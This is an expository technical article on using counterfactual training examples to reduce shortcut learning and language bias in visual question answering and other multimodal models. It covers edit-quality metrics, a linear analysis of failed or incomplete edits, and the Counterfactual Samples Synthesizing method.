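# Counterfactual training examples for debiasing multimodal models, and how their quality affects what is learned

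## Shortcuts in multimodal models and what a counterfactual example is

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, most often an image and text. In visual question answering (VQA), a standard task for such models, the model answers a written question about an image. For example, it might be given a photograph of bananas on a kitchen table and asked "What colour are the bananas?" If it correctly answers "yellow", it may have located the bananas and registered their colour. Or it may have learned from its training data that the answer to questions about the colour of bananas is nearly always "yellow", in which case it would have given the same answer with any photograph, or with none. The correct answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, but testing the model on a photograph of green bananas would.

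A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it. Language bias is the shortcut of answering from the question's wording without using the image. One remedy is to add counterfactual examples to the training data, which are made by changing one thing in an existing example and keeping the rest the same. For example, a photo of yellow bananas on a table can be edited to make the bananas green, so that the answer to "What color are the bananas?" changes from "yellow" to "green". Because the same question now has two answers in the training data, the model has to use the image to choose between them. This works only if the edit comes out as intended, and editing tools fail in several ways.

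### Language bias and the VQA-CP benchmark

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave visual question answering its familiar form in *VQA*. They gathered more than 760,000 questions about photographs and clip-art scenes and had ten people answer each one. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave the same answer, so it gets full marks if at least three people gave it.

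The answers in this dataset are lopsided. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that always answers "yes" reaches 87% accuracy on questions beginning "Do you see a", because the question writers could see the image and tended to ask about things in it.

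Goyal and colleagues responded with a second version of the dataset, VQA v2. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one to which the question still applied but with a different answer. A model that uses only the question must then get one of the two images wrong. The strongest model they tested, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Questions about the color of bananas were difficult, for example, because the collection has so few that are not yellow. This is a practical reason to make counterfactual images instead of searching for them.

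Answer frequencies in VQA v2 remained similar between the training and test parts, so a model could still benefit from any remaining imbalance at test time. To prevent this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-split the data in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by answer and question type, meaning the first few words. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" is in a different group. They used a greedy procedure to assign each whole group to either the training or the test part. After placing a group in the test part, the procedure found the unassigned group that covered most of the words still missing from training and placed it in training. It stopped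 adding to the test part when that part held about a third of the data.

For VQA v2 this produced about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The two sets use the same kind of photographs, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training, but the sets differ in which answers go with which question type. In the split of the older dataset, for instance, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set.

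An in-domain test uses data distributed like the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data distributed differently. Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tried scored much lower out of distribution. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model of the time, scored 52.0% when trained and tested on VQA v2 and 25.0% on VQA-CP v2. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues pointed out that, for each of the 65 question prefixes in VQA-CP, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, which a method can exploit without using the image any better.

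The problem persists in current models, though they are far stronger. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The models could therefore answer much of those benchmarks from the text alone, but they may still use an image when they have one. Edited images are a better test of whether they do.

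Models did much better on edited images when the edit changed a colour than when it changed a count. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects, and three mid-sized models named the colour shown more than 80% of the time, for example calling a blue strawberry blue. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models on pairs of images, one ordinary and one edited to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three quarters of their errors on the edited images, the models gave the usual count.

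Strictly speaking, much of this is not language bias. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed, so recognizing the parrot in the picture seems to trigger the usual number. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the term's original meaning, in which a model completes a caption about women playing a game on the beach with "volleyball", although the picture shows them playing soccer. In such cases, the models could usually confirm that the right activity was present when asked directly (64–93% of the time, depending on the model), but they were much worse at rejecting the false statement that the women were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues also caution that tests with counterfactual images assume that models can handle such images, which nobody has verified.

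### Label-changing and label-preserving edits

A label-changing edit alters the content that determines the answer, so the correct answer changes, while a label-preserving edit alters something irrelevant to the answer and leaves it the same. Either kind can apply to the image or the text, and each has its own core content, the part of the input that the edit is meant to leave untouched.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer | Core content |
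|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing, image | Remove one of the objects that the question asks the model to count | Falls by one | The other counted objects, the rest of the scene, the question |
| Label-preserving, image | Remove a person from a photograph when the question is about the colour of a surfboard | Stays the same | The surfboard, the rest of the scene, the question |
| Label-changing, text | With a picture of a blue strawberry, turn "What color is this strawberry?" into "What color are most strawberries?" | Changes from "blue" to "red" | The image, and the question's topic |
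| Label-preserving, text | Turn "Is it safe to turn left?" into "Can one safely turn left?" | Stays the same | The image, and the question's meaning |

Both image edits come from *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), which automated the removal of objects from VQA v2 photographs. Its program treats an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentions it, using a list of synonyms for 80 object categories. It does not remove objects that cover a tenth of the image or more, because the gap would be hard to fill convincingly. The relevance rule is rough, since whether it is safe to turn left, for example, depends on cars that the question never mentions.

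After the label-preserving removals, the three models that Agarwal and colleagues tested changed between 6.5% and 17.9% of their answers. The least stable model went from right to wrong in 7.4% of cases and from wrong to right in 6.9%. Damage to the picture alone would not readily explain so many improvements, so the removed objects had evidently influenced answers to questions that did not concern them.

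Three defects are common to all these kinds of edit. In a failed edit, the intended change does not happen but the label is updated as if it had. For example, the bananas are still yellow but the answer is now "green". A side effect is an unintended change to the core content, as when the table turns green along with the fruit. An editing artefact is a trace of the editing tool, such as an odd texture around the bananas, which a model can detect and use as a new shortcut. There is no reason to expect all three defects to harm a model equally.

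Counterfactual generation means making such examples for training. Counterfactual inference leaves the training data unchanged. In *Counterfactual VQA*, for example, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) estimate how much the question alone affects each answer's score and subtract that effect when the model answers. The two methods can be combined, as Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) do in *Beyond Spurious Signals*.

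### CLIP, contrastive training and diffusion models

Besides VQA systems, researchers have used counterfactual examples to train two broad families of model. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these families by where they combine image and text. Multimodal language models feed the image and the question together into a language model, which writes the answer. Dual encoders turn the image and the text separately into vectors and choose the best-scoring pair. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, whose vectors lie close together when an image and a text match.

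CLIP gets this property from contrastive training, which takes a batch of images with their captions, raises the similarity of each true pair and lowers that of every false one. Most false pairs are easy to reject because a rough idea of the topic is enough, as when a photograph of a dog is paired with a caption about a train, for example. A hard negative is a wrong image or caption that resembles the right one so closely that only the detail in which they differ can separate them, and a good label-changing edit produces such an example.

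Recent work mostly uses diffusion models to create images. These models turn noise into an image step by step, usually guided by text. To edit an existing image, they can start from a partly noised copy or redraw only a marked region.

### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual image

No photograph shows how those same bananas would have looked if they were green, so there is nothing to compare an edited image with directly. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) instead identify properties that any correct counterfactual must have. They treat the editor as a function f(x, a, b), where x is the original image, a its present attributes and b the attributes it should have after the edit. They derive three measures from the theory of causal models, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*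 (2025) applies these measures to a diffusion-based generator.

Effectiveness is whether the intended change happened. If A is a function that extracts the attributes from an image, A(f(x, a, b)) should equal b. In practice A is usually another trained model, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that it may also use shortcuts. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes effectiveness as typically the hardest of the three to measure without bias, since this would ideally require an oracle. The counting results above suggest that the bias can be severe. If A counted two ears on most rabbits, whatever the picture showed, it would reject correct edits to the ears and accept failed attempts to restore the usual two.

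Composition measures whether a null edit, which sets an attribute to the value it already has, leaves the image unchanged. The output f(x, a, a) should equal x, and the distance between the two images measures the damage. Repeating the null edit makes small corruptions visible. Because the test never changes the attribute, it can miss side effects that appear only with a real edit.

To test reversibility, one edits the image and then edits it back. The result, f(f(x, a, b), b, a), should again be x. This assumes that the edit can be undone, which is often doubtful. For example, once a person has been removed from a beach scene, the image no longer shows who it was. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out a worse problem: an editor that always returns the original image unchanged gets perfect scores for both composition and reversibility, so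 neither score means much without effectiveness.

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) drop reversibility because edits cannot always be undone, and they add two measures. One is minimality, which is whether the edited image differs from the original only in the chosen attribute. They estimate it from distances in a trained model's internal representation. The edited image should have moved away from its old class, but not as far as unrelated images of the new class. The score reflects how much the image changed but gives little information about where, so a small change in the wrong place can still score well.

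Realism is whether the generated images look like real ones. It is usually measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Lower is better. FID does not compare each edited image with its own original. On photographs of faces with several linked attributes, one generator in the benchmark had the best FID, 27.9 against 35.7 for the runner-up, even though it failed to preserve people's identity and background. A good FID also does not prove that the images are free of editing artefacts, since an artefact too faint to affect the FID may still be regular enough for a model to learn. A set of images of blue strawberries may also score poorly because of the unusual colour, which is what makes the images useful.

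These measures come from research that defines a counterfactual more strictly than "change one thing and keep the rest". Melistas and colleagues consider it a mistake if an editor turns a bearded man into a woman but keeps the beard, because the beard depends causally on sex. They exclude text-prompted diffusion editors from the main comparison partly because these do not model such dependencies. Training against shortcuts can require the opposite, because it aims to break up features that usually occur together, and the training data may lack improbable combinations.

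None of the five measures tests whether the new label is correct. Suppose the question is "Are the bananas ripe?" and a program turns the bananas green but keeps the answer "yes" because it treats colour as irrelevant. The image may pass every check even though the label is wrong. Unedited images can have the same problem. The second images in VQA v2 are ordinary photographs, free of side effects and artefacts, yet for about 9% of the questions the majority answer to the new image was the same as the old one.

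People do most of the label checking. Alzahrani and colleagues inspected every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. Agarwal and colleagues had three people judge about 5,000 of their edited examples, and all three accepted the answer for 91% of them. They chose these examples by analysing where the three models changed their answers after an edit, so the figure may not hold for the whole set. Checkers' accuracy also depends on how they view the images. Kang and colleagues gave participants two-option questions from ten benchmarks. Participants averaged 81% when they read the question first and viewed the image at their own pace, and 67% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question.

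## What correct and faulty edits teach a simple classifier

We can calculate exactly what a linear classifier learns from a given set of edits, so it is a useful first test of which defects in the edits matter. Joshi and He (2021) used this approach in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to explain why training on counterfactual examples had made text models more robust in some experiments but not in others.

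### Joshi and He's linear model

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features x_r, which determine the label, follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_r. The shortcut features x_s, which only correlate with the label, follow one with mean yμ_s, so both means switch sign with the label. At test time, x_r keeps its relation to y, but x_s may not. This difference doesn't appear in the training data, so a classifier fitted by least squares gives weight to both.

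A label-changing edit flips y and shifts the features. The optimal edit shifts all the determining features by −2yμ_r, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcut unchanged. Each shortcut value then occurs equally often with both labels in the combined set of originals and counterfactuals. A classifier trained on this set gives the shortcut zero weight and is identical to the robust classifier, which uses only the determining features.

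Suppose the determining features form two groups, r1 and r2, and the edits change only r1. Because r2 stays the same while the label flips, it becomes uncorrelated with the label, like the shortcut, and the classifier uses neither. Joshi and He show that such partial edits can be worse than no augmentation. They assume unlimited data, features with unit variance, means μ_r and μ_s of length 1, and a test set in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Let a be the squared length of r1's mean, which is the share of the determining features' strength that the edits cover. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and the robust classifier's, and it is 1/6 without augmentation.

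Joshi and He calculate that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when a is below about 0.767. Their proof leaves out the correlation between r1 and r2, which exists because both depend on the label. Including it makes the error from incomplete edits (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which exceeds 1/6, the error with no edits, only when a is below 1/2. The result therefore still holds, but for a narrower range of edits.

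The threshold is also 1/2 if one takes the sign of the output as the predicted label and counts correct answers, as this table does for three kinds of test:

| Training data | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual examples | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to all determining features | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits covering three quarters of their strength | 81% | 81% | 81% |
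| Edits covering half | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edits covering a quarter | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Even perfect edits lower in-domain accuracy from 92% to 84%, because the shortcut is informative there. The last column resembles VQA-CP, where answer frequencies are roughly inverted. On such a test, edits that cover only a quarter of what matters still appear to work.

### One example with four sets of edits

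Suppose a model answers the question "Can the cars go?" about photographs of traffic lights, and half the answers are "yes". The colour of the lit lamp (r1) and its position (r2) each determine the answer in every photograph, since green is at the bottom. Daylight is a shortcut (s), because 90% of the "yes" photographs show daytime and 90% of the "no" photographs show night. The shortcut is easy to learn because brightness fills the whole picture, while the lamp covers a few pixels.

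Each original image gets one counterfactual with the opposite label. The table shows the percentage of all training images, including counterfactuals, in which each feature agrees with the label. A feature at 50% predicts the label no better than chance on its own.

| Edits | Colour (r1) | Position (r2) | Daylight (s) | Editing artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% | – |
| Colour and position both flip | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
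| Only colour flips | 100% | 50% | 50% | – |
| Both should flip, but one edit in four fails | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% | – |
| Both flip, only from "yes" to "no", and each edit leaves a trace | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

When colour and position both flip, daylight matches the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the counterfactuals, which averages to 50%. The same happens to every feature that the edits leave unchanged, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

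Label-preserving edits are more selective. Turning day into night while keeping the answer brings daylight to 50% and leaves colour and position at 100%, but any unedited shortcut remains. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) analyses such a case, in which a hidden attribute correlates with the edited one without being caused by it. Models trained to give the same answer before and after the edit were less robust to the hidden attribute than ordinarily trained models.

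Some augmentations break no correlation. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, considered handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their shapes. Pasting together patches from different images leaves the correlation in place, because each patch keeps its original pairing of shape and colour. Changing the digit's shape independently of the colours breaks the correlation.

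### Incomplete edits in human-edited text

If an editor recolours the lamp red but leaves it at the bottom, the model learns that position is irrelevant. It will then fail on photographs where glare has washed out the colour, even though the original data could have taught it to use position.

Joshi and He found similar losses in text. Their models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People had edited the sentences to change the label, and Joshi and He sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words or changing a negation. They compared a model trained on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type with one trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replace a word and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that change a negation.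 *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the same pattern "myopia".

Incomplete edits do less harm when they vary in type and make up a small share of the training data. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, the model trained on insertions did as well on negation as the model trained without edits (77.3% for both). In a reading task with yes/no questions, where edits made up about 7% of the data, training on word replacements improved accuracy on edits to quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

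### Random failures and systematic ones

If one edit in four fails but its label is still flipped, colour agrees with the label in all of the originals and 75% of the counterfactuals, or 87.5% overall. Daylight still agrees with the label 50% of the time, because the edit doesn't affect daylight whether or not the lamp changes.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is relatively harmless. In ordinary data, noise in a determining feature makes a linear model rely more on the shortcut, which still carries some of the information the noise destroyed. Once edits have broken the link between shortcut and label, the shortcut no longer carries that information, so the model relies on the determining feature even if it is noisy.

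However, the errors in failed edits have some structure. In most of these edits, colour and daylight both still match the old label, so both cues are wrong at once. A flexible model could learn that a green lamp means "yes" with 97% probability at night but only 81% by day. It would still answer "yes" in both cases, so the failures would affect only its confidence.

Deleting the failed edits brings colour back to 100%, but daylight rises to about 56% if their originals stay in the training set without a counterpart. Deleting both members of each failed pair keeps daylight at 50%. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reuses failed edits instead. A teacher, which may be a person or a program, checks whether each edit changed the determining feature. If it did not, the edited image goes back into the training data with the original's label. This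 turns a failed label-changing edit into a label-preserving one, which teaches the model to ignore whatever the edit changed by mistake.

Side effects are worse than random failures if they follow the correlations in the data. Suppose one edit in four turns day into night as well as green into red. Colour stays at 100%, but daylight rises from 50% to 60%, and it would return to 90% if every edit did this. Real generators make such mistakes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that editing a medical finding in chest X-rays with a standard diffusion method also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

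Generators can also fail systematically. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tried to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in the training data, and only 1.3% of the edits succeeded, as measured by a classifier. If all of those images were given flipped labels, the determining feature would agree with the label only about half the time.

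An edit can also change the shortcut instead of the determining feature. If one in four edits does this, colour falls to 87.5% and daylight rises to 60%. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, studied this mistake in text, where a program first selects the passage to edit. They count augmentation as successful if the shortcut loses more information about the label than the determining passage does. An earlier analysis had suggested that only a low rate of wrong selections was tolerable and that the selectors in use were not accurate enough, yet those selectors had helped in practice.

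Plyler and Chi's explanation is that some errors do less damage than that analysis assumed. Their example is a beer review labeled "good smell" that reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the program picks the taste sentence by mistake and changes it to "It tastes terrible", the new label makes taste look relevant. If it replaces the taste sentence with "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself, but the misleading information about taste is gone and the new sentence matches the new label. An absurd image can therefore be a better training example than a plausible one. Plyler and Chi also repeat the process, using each newly trained model to select passages for the next round. In their simplified model, selection improves with each round if the initial error rate is below a threshold, but above that threshold the program converges on the shortcut. On eight text datasets,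 the repeated version beat the methods they compared it with.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tested weak label-preserving edits in a simulation. Each edit moved the shortcut only part of the way to its intended new value. Even when edits moved it about a fifth of the intended distance, augmentation beat the alternatives, such as giving more weight to rare combinations. They also proved an upper bound on the error, which grows with the statistical distance between generated and true counterfactuals. Statistical distance does not distinguish harmless deviations from those that correlate with the label, so it gives little guidance on which defects to fix.

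### Editing artefacts as a new shortcut

In the last row of the table, all the originals are "yes" photographs and every edit leaves a faint trace around the lamp, so the trace appears in all of the "no" images and none of the "yes" images. A model can fit the training data perfectly by detecting the trace, but it will then answer "yes" to every unedited photograph.

Human editors can create artefacts too. In the sentence pairs that Joshi and He studied, the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". On sentence pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

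An obvious remedy is to edit in both directions. If equal numbers of edits change "no" to "yes" and "yes" to "no", and both leave the same trace, the trace appears equally often with each label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this to models that score answers, by improving rejected answers and degrading preferred ones. It also adds pairs labelled as ties, because edits to the qualities that matter often change irrelevant ones too.

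In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) keeps the sentence with the suspicious phrase unchanged and has a language model rewrite the other sentence so that the label changes. Phrases such as "nobody is", which had predicted "contradiction" almost perfectly, then appeared with that label exactly half the time. The share of pairs in which the model classified both examples correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

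Editing in both directions does not remove the shortcut for a model that can combine features. In the traffic-light data, daylight agrees with the label in 90% of the unedited images and 10% of the edited ones. A model could therefore predict the label that daylight suggests when an image has no editing trace, and the opposite label when it has one. It would be right 90% of the time without using the lamp. A deep network can represent this rule, but a linear classifier that receives daylight and the trace as separate inputs cannot. The same doubt applies to Román Jaimes's result, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so any trace in the rewritten sentences would appear in both.

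In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove more generally that no matter how synthetic images are added to a biased set of real ones, a classifier can still predict the label from the shortcut combined with whether the image is real or synthetic. This is because adding images does not change the correlation between the shortcut and the label among the real ones.

They then measured the harm from these artefacts on photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds correlated with the class. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background was 30.6% after training on real images alone. Mixing in generated images raised it to 48.9% or 59.5%, depending on how they balanced the data. Training first on balanced generated images and then on real ones raised it to 72.6%. This suggests that artefacts reduced the benefit of mixing but did not come close to eliminating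 it.

Both images in each pair can be regenerated by also passing the original through the editor, with a null edit. Every training image then carries the editor's trace, so the presence of the trace does not predict the label. The theorem no longer applies, because the training set contains no unedited images. This works only if a null edit leaves the same trace as a real one, which is doubtful if the real edit redraws a larger area. Any damage from the editor also affects every training image but none of the test images.

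Similarly, a classifier tested on edits from the same generator that made its training examples could seem robust merely because it had learned to match that generator's edits. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) therefore uses one generator to make the training examples and another to test the classifier.

### Where deep multimodal networks differ

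The percentages above are based on a short list of features that an editor can change one at a time. A deep network learns its own features from pixels and words, and may use some that nobody has listed, possibly after seeing very few examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added an artificial pattern to a handful of training images of one class. The networks learned to associate the pattern with that class, so even a rare artefact may be harmful.

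The linear model also gives each feature a fixed weight. In visual question answering, which features matter depends on the question. The lamp's colour determines the answer to "Can the cars go?" but is irrelevant to "How many cars are there?" A model that adds a score for the image to a score for the question cannot represent this dependence. Training on edited pairs discourages a model from relying on the question alone, but does not guarantee that it will use the right part of the image.

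Least squares with unlimited data has a single best solution, which depends only on the correlations in the data. A deep network's solution also depends on its starting point and on which features it learns first, and a large network can memorize wrong labels. Most multimodal models are pretrained, so they already have many useful features before they see an edited example, which can reduce the benefit of edits. Joshi and He trained two pretrained language models on the edited sentence pairs and tested them on a different dataset. Compared with training on unedited data, the weaker model, BERT, improved slightly (from 59.7% to 60.2%), while the stronger one, RoBERTa, got worse (from 73.8% to 70.0%).

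Contrastive models such as CLIP differ more from the example because they have no fixed set of labels. What they learn from an edited image depends on the other images and captions in the batch.

Kaushik and colleagues concede that their linear model differs from real text, and it differs at least as much from images. The calculations show what information a set of edits makes available, but a network may use that information differently than the linear classifier does. Even so, if a shortcut still predicts the label after the edits, a network can reduce its training error by continuing to use it.

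### Why there is no single correct counterfactual image

Some features depend causally on others, as hair colour does on age, so an editor that makes a man look older may also need to turn his hair grey. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that observed images and their labels are almost never enough to determine how such dependent features should change, and that adding a causal diagram, which shows which features influence which, is not enough either.

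In one of their examples, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and in the diagram, age affects hair colour. This information doesn't determine how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have it if he were old. If being grey when young is independent of being grey when old, the probability is 40%. If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, the 40% is made up of the 20% who go grey early and another 20% who come from the remaining 80% of the population, so the probability is 20/80, or 25%.

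Unlabelled features add to the uncertainty. Suppose half of all people smile in photographs, whatever their age. The photographs would look the same whether ageing had no effect on whether a given person smiles or turned every smile into a neutral face and every neutral face into a smile.

Stronger assumptions can single out one answer. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) proves that a diffusion editor recovers the true counterfactual under certain conditions, including that the editor can encode and reconstruct an image without loss, and that the encoded remainder is independent of the attributes that influence the image. If reconstruction is imperfect, the error in the counterfactual is bounded. But perfect reconstruction alone is not enough. In the smiling example, an editor could reproduce every original exactly and still misrepresent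 how ageing affects a smile.

Pan and Bareinboim relax the goal instead. The user names the features that matter, and the editor must keep the probability of each change to them within the range the data and diagram allow. For the young man's hair, that range is 25% to 50%. Other features may change freely.

Training against shortcuts needs even less than this. The new label must be right, and features that do not determine the label must not predict it. If the question is whether the man is old, edits that give him grey hair 25% or 40% of the time can both be useful, even though at most one of those rates can be correct. The 2026 study *To do(x) or not to do(x)* offers some practical support. It trained generators on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs correlated strongly with the patient's sex, and adding the generated images to a classifier's training data still improved its results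 on unbiased test data.

Problems arise if an editor always assumes the most likely interpretation of the original. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of a model that judges whether product reviews are helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. A cheerful review usually comes from a satisfied customer, so an editor asked to reverse the sentiment writes a negative version. But the reviewer may have disliked the product and been sarcastic, and then the reversed version would be neutral in tone. If the editor never considers sarcasm, the model gets no neutral versions and may treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues therefore recommend making counterfactuals for all the likely interpretations of each original.

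## Masking objects and words: Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing

Editing a photograph so that the answer changes requires finding the part that determines the answer. In *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) used the VQA model itself to find that part during training, then deleted it. Their method, Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing (CSS), needs neither an image generator nor new human annotations. It reached 58.95% on VQA-CP v2, a record at the time, but later experiments suggest that deleting the right part contributed little to this score.

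### One training example, step by step

Suppose the training data include a photograph of a man in a green tie, with the question "What color is the man's tie?" An object detector finds 36 regions in the photograph, such as the tie, the shirt and the whole man, and describes each with a vector v_i of 2,048 numbers. The VQA model receives these vectors instead of the pixels. CSS masks an object by leaving out its vector.

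CSS trains the model on the original example, makes one counterfactual from it, and trains on that too. To edit the image, it takes four steps:

1. It extracts the nouns from the question and answer and compares them with the detector's name for each region, using the cosine similarity of their word vectors. The most similar regions form a shortlist.
2. It scores each shortlisted region by its effect on P, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The score is s_i = Σ_d ∂P/∂v_id, the sum of P's derivatives with respect to the region's 2,048 numbers.
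3. It selects the smallest set of top-scoring regions for which Σ_selected exp(s_i) / Σ_shortlist exp(s_j) is above 0.65, and masks them.
4. It runs the model on the selected regions alone to decide which of the original answers to remove from the label.

For example, if the tie, shirt and man score 2, 0.5 and 0, the tie's share is 74% and CSS masks only the tie. If the tie scored 1, its share would be 51%, so CSS would mask the shirt as well.

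For about half the examples, CSS edits the question instead. It keeps the words that mark the question type ("what color"), scores the other words by the same kind of gradient, and replaces the highest-scoring one with a placeholder. "What color is the man's tie?" becomes "What color is the man's ___?", and the model gets this question with the full photograph. To choose the label, CSS runs the model on a question in which only "what color" and "tie" remain.

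### Dynamic answer assignment

The fourth step replaces human labelling. CSS takes the model's N most probable answers given only the selected regions, a⁺, and removes them from the set of original answers, a, so the new label is a⁻ = a \ a⁺. The assignment is dynamic because it depends on the model's current predictions, so the same edit can get a different label later in training.

The method assumes that if the model can answer "green" from the tie alone, the photograph without the tie should no longer support that answer. Since ten people answered each question, the original label a may also contain "teal". If the model's top answers include "green" but not "teal", "teal" stays in the new label. If they include both, the new label is empty, and the target score is zero for every possible answer. Chen and colleagues describe such a label as "not green", but it doesn't mark any other colour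 as correct.

An empty label is reasonable for a question that assumes the masked tie is still there, but it is wrong for "Is the man wearing a tie?", where masking the tie changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". CSS only removes answers, so it cannot supply the "no". Similarly, if the question asks for the number of ties and one of two is masked, CSS can remove "2" but cannot replace it with "1".

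Even in the simple colour example, the label is wrong in two of four possible cases:

| Does the masking remove the tie? | Is "green" among the model's top answers given only the selected regions? | New label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Empty | Yes |
| Yes | No | "Green" | No, the tie is gone |
| No | Yes | Empty | No, the tie is still there |
| No | No | "Green" | Yes |

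In the second row, the model learns to answer "green" without seeing a tie, which reinforces language bias. The third row is a failed edit.

### When the model that selects the objects is biased

Suppose the model has learned to answer "green" to most questions about ties, whatever the image shows. The regions then have almost no effect on the probability of "green", so their scores are all close to zero and their shares are nearly equal. With nine regions on the shortlist, CSS would have to mask six, chosen almost at random, to exceed 0.65. Those six would still have a good chance of including the tie, because the shortlist depends on the detector and the word vectors, not on the VQA model. This may be why accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues made the shortlist longer.

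The relabelling has no such protection. A biased model has "green" among its top answers whichever image regions it receives, so CSS removes "green" from the label whether or not it has masked the tie. More generally, CSS tends to remove the answers that are common for the question type and keep the rare ones. This penalizes common answers, which helps on VQA-CP because answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training.

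Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to language bias. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method, shows shortlists that include irrelevant objects, such as a traffic sign. It also shows cases where the region with the highest gradient score has little to do with the question. The detector may also have missed the tie. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that detectors often miss or misidentify the relevant objects.

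The regions also overlap, so the tie may remain visible in another one. The 2021 version therefore masks any region that overlaps a selected one by at least 60% (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). This rule masks near-duplicates of the tie region, but not a region showing the whole man, because the tie is such a small part of that region that the overlap is far below 60%.

### Results by base model

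Chen and colleagues added CSS to a plain model, UpDn, and to three "ensemble" methods, which train the main model together with a second model that gets only the question. The table shows overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2, in percent:

| Base model | Without CSS | Question masking | Object masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn (plain) | 39.68 | 40.05 | 40.98 | 41.16 |
| PoE (ensemble) | 39.86 | 40.73 | 49.65 | 48.32 |
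| RUBi (ensemble) | 45.23 | 46.31 | 46.00 | 46.67 |
| LMH (ensemble) | 52.45 | 56.66 | 58.23 | 58.95 |

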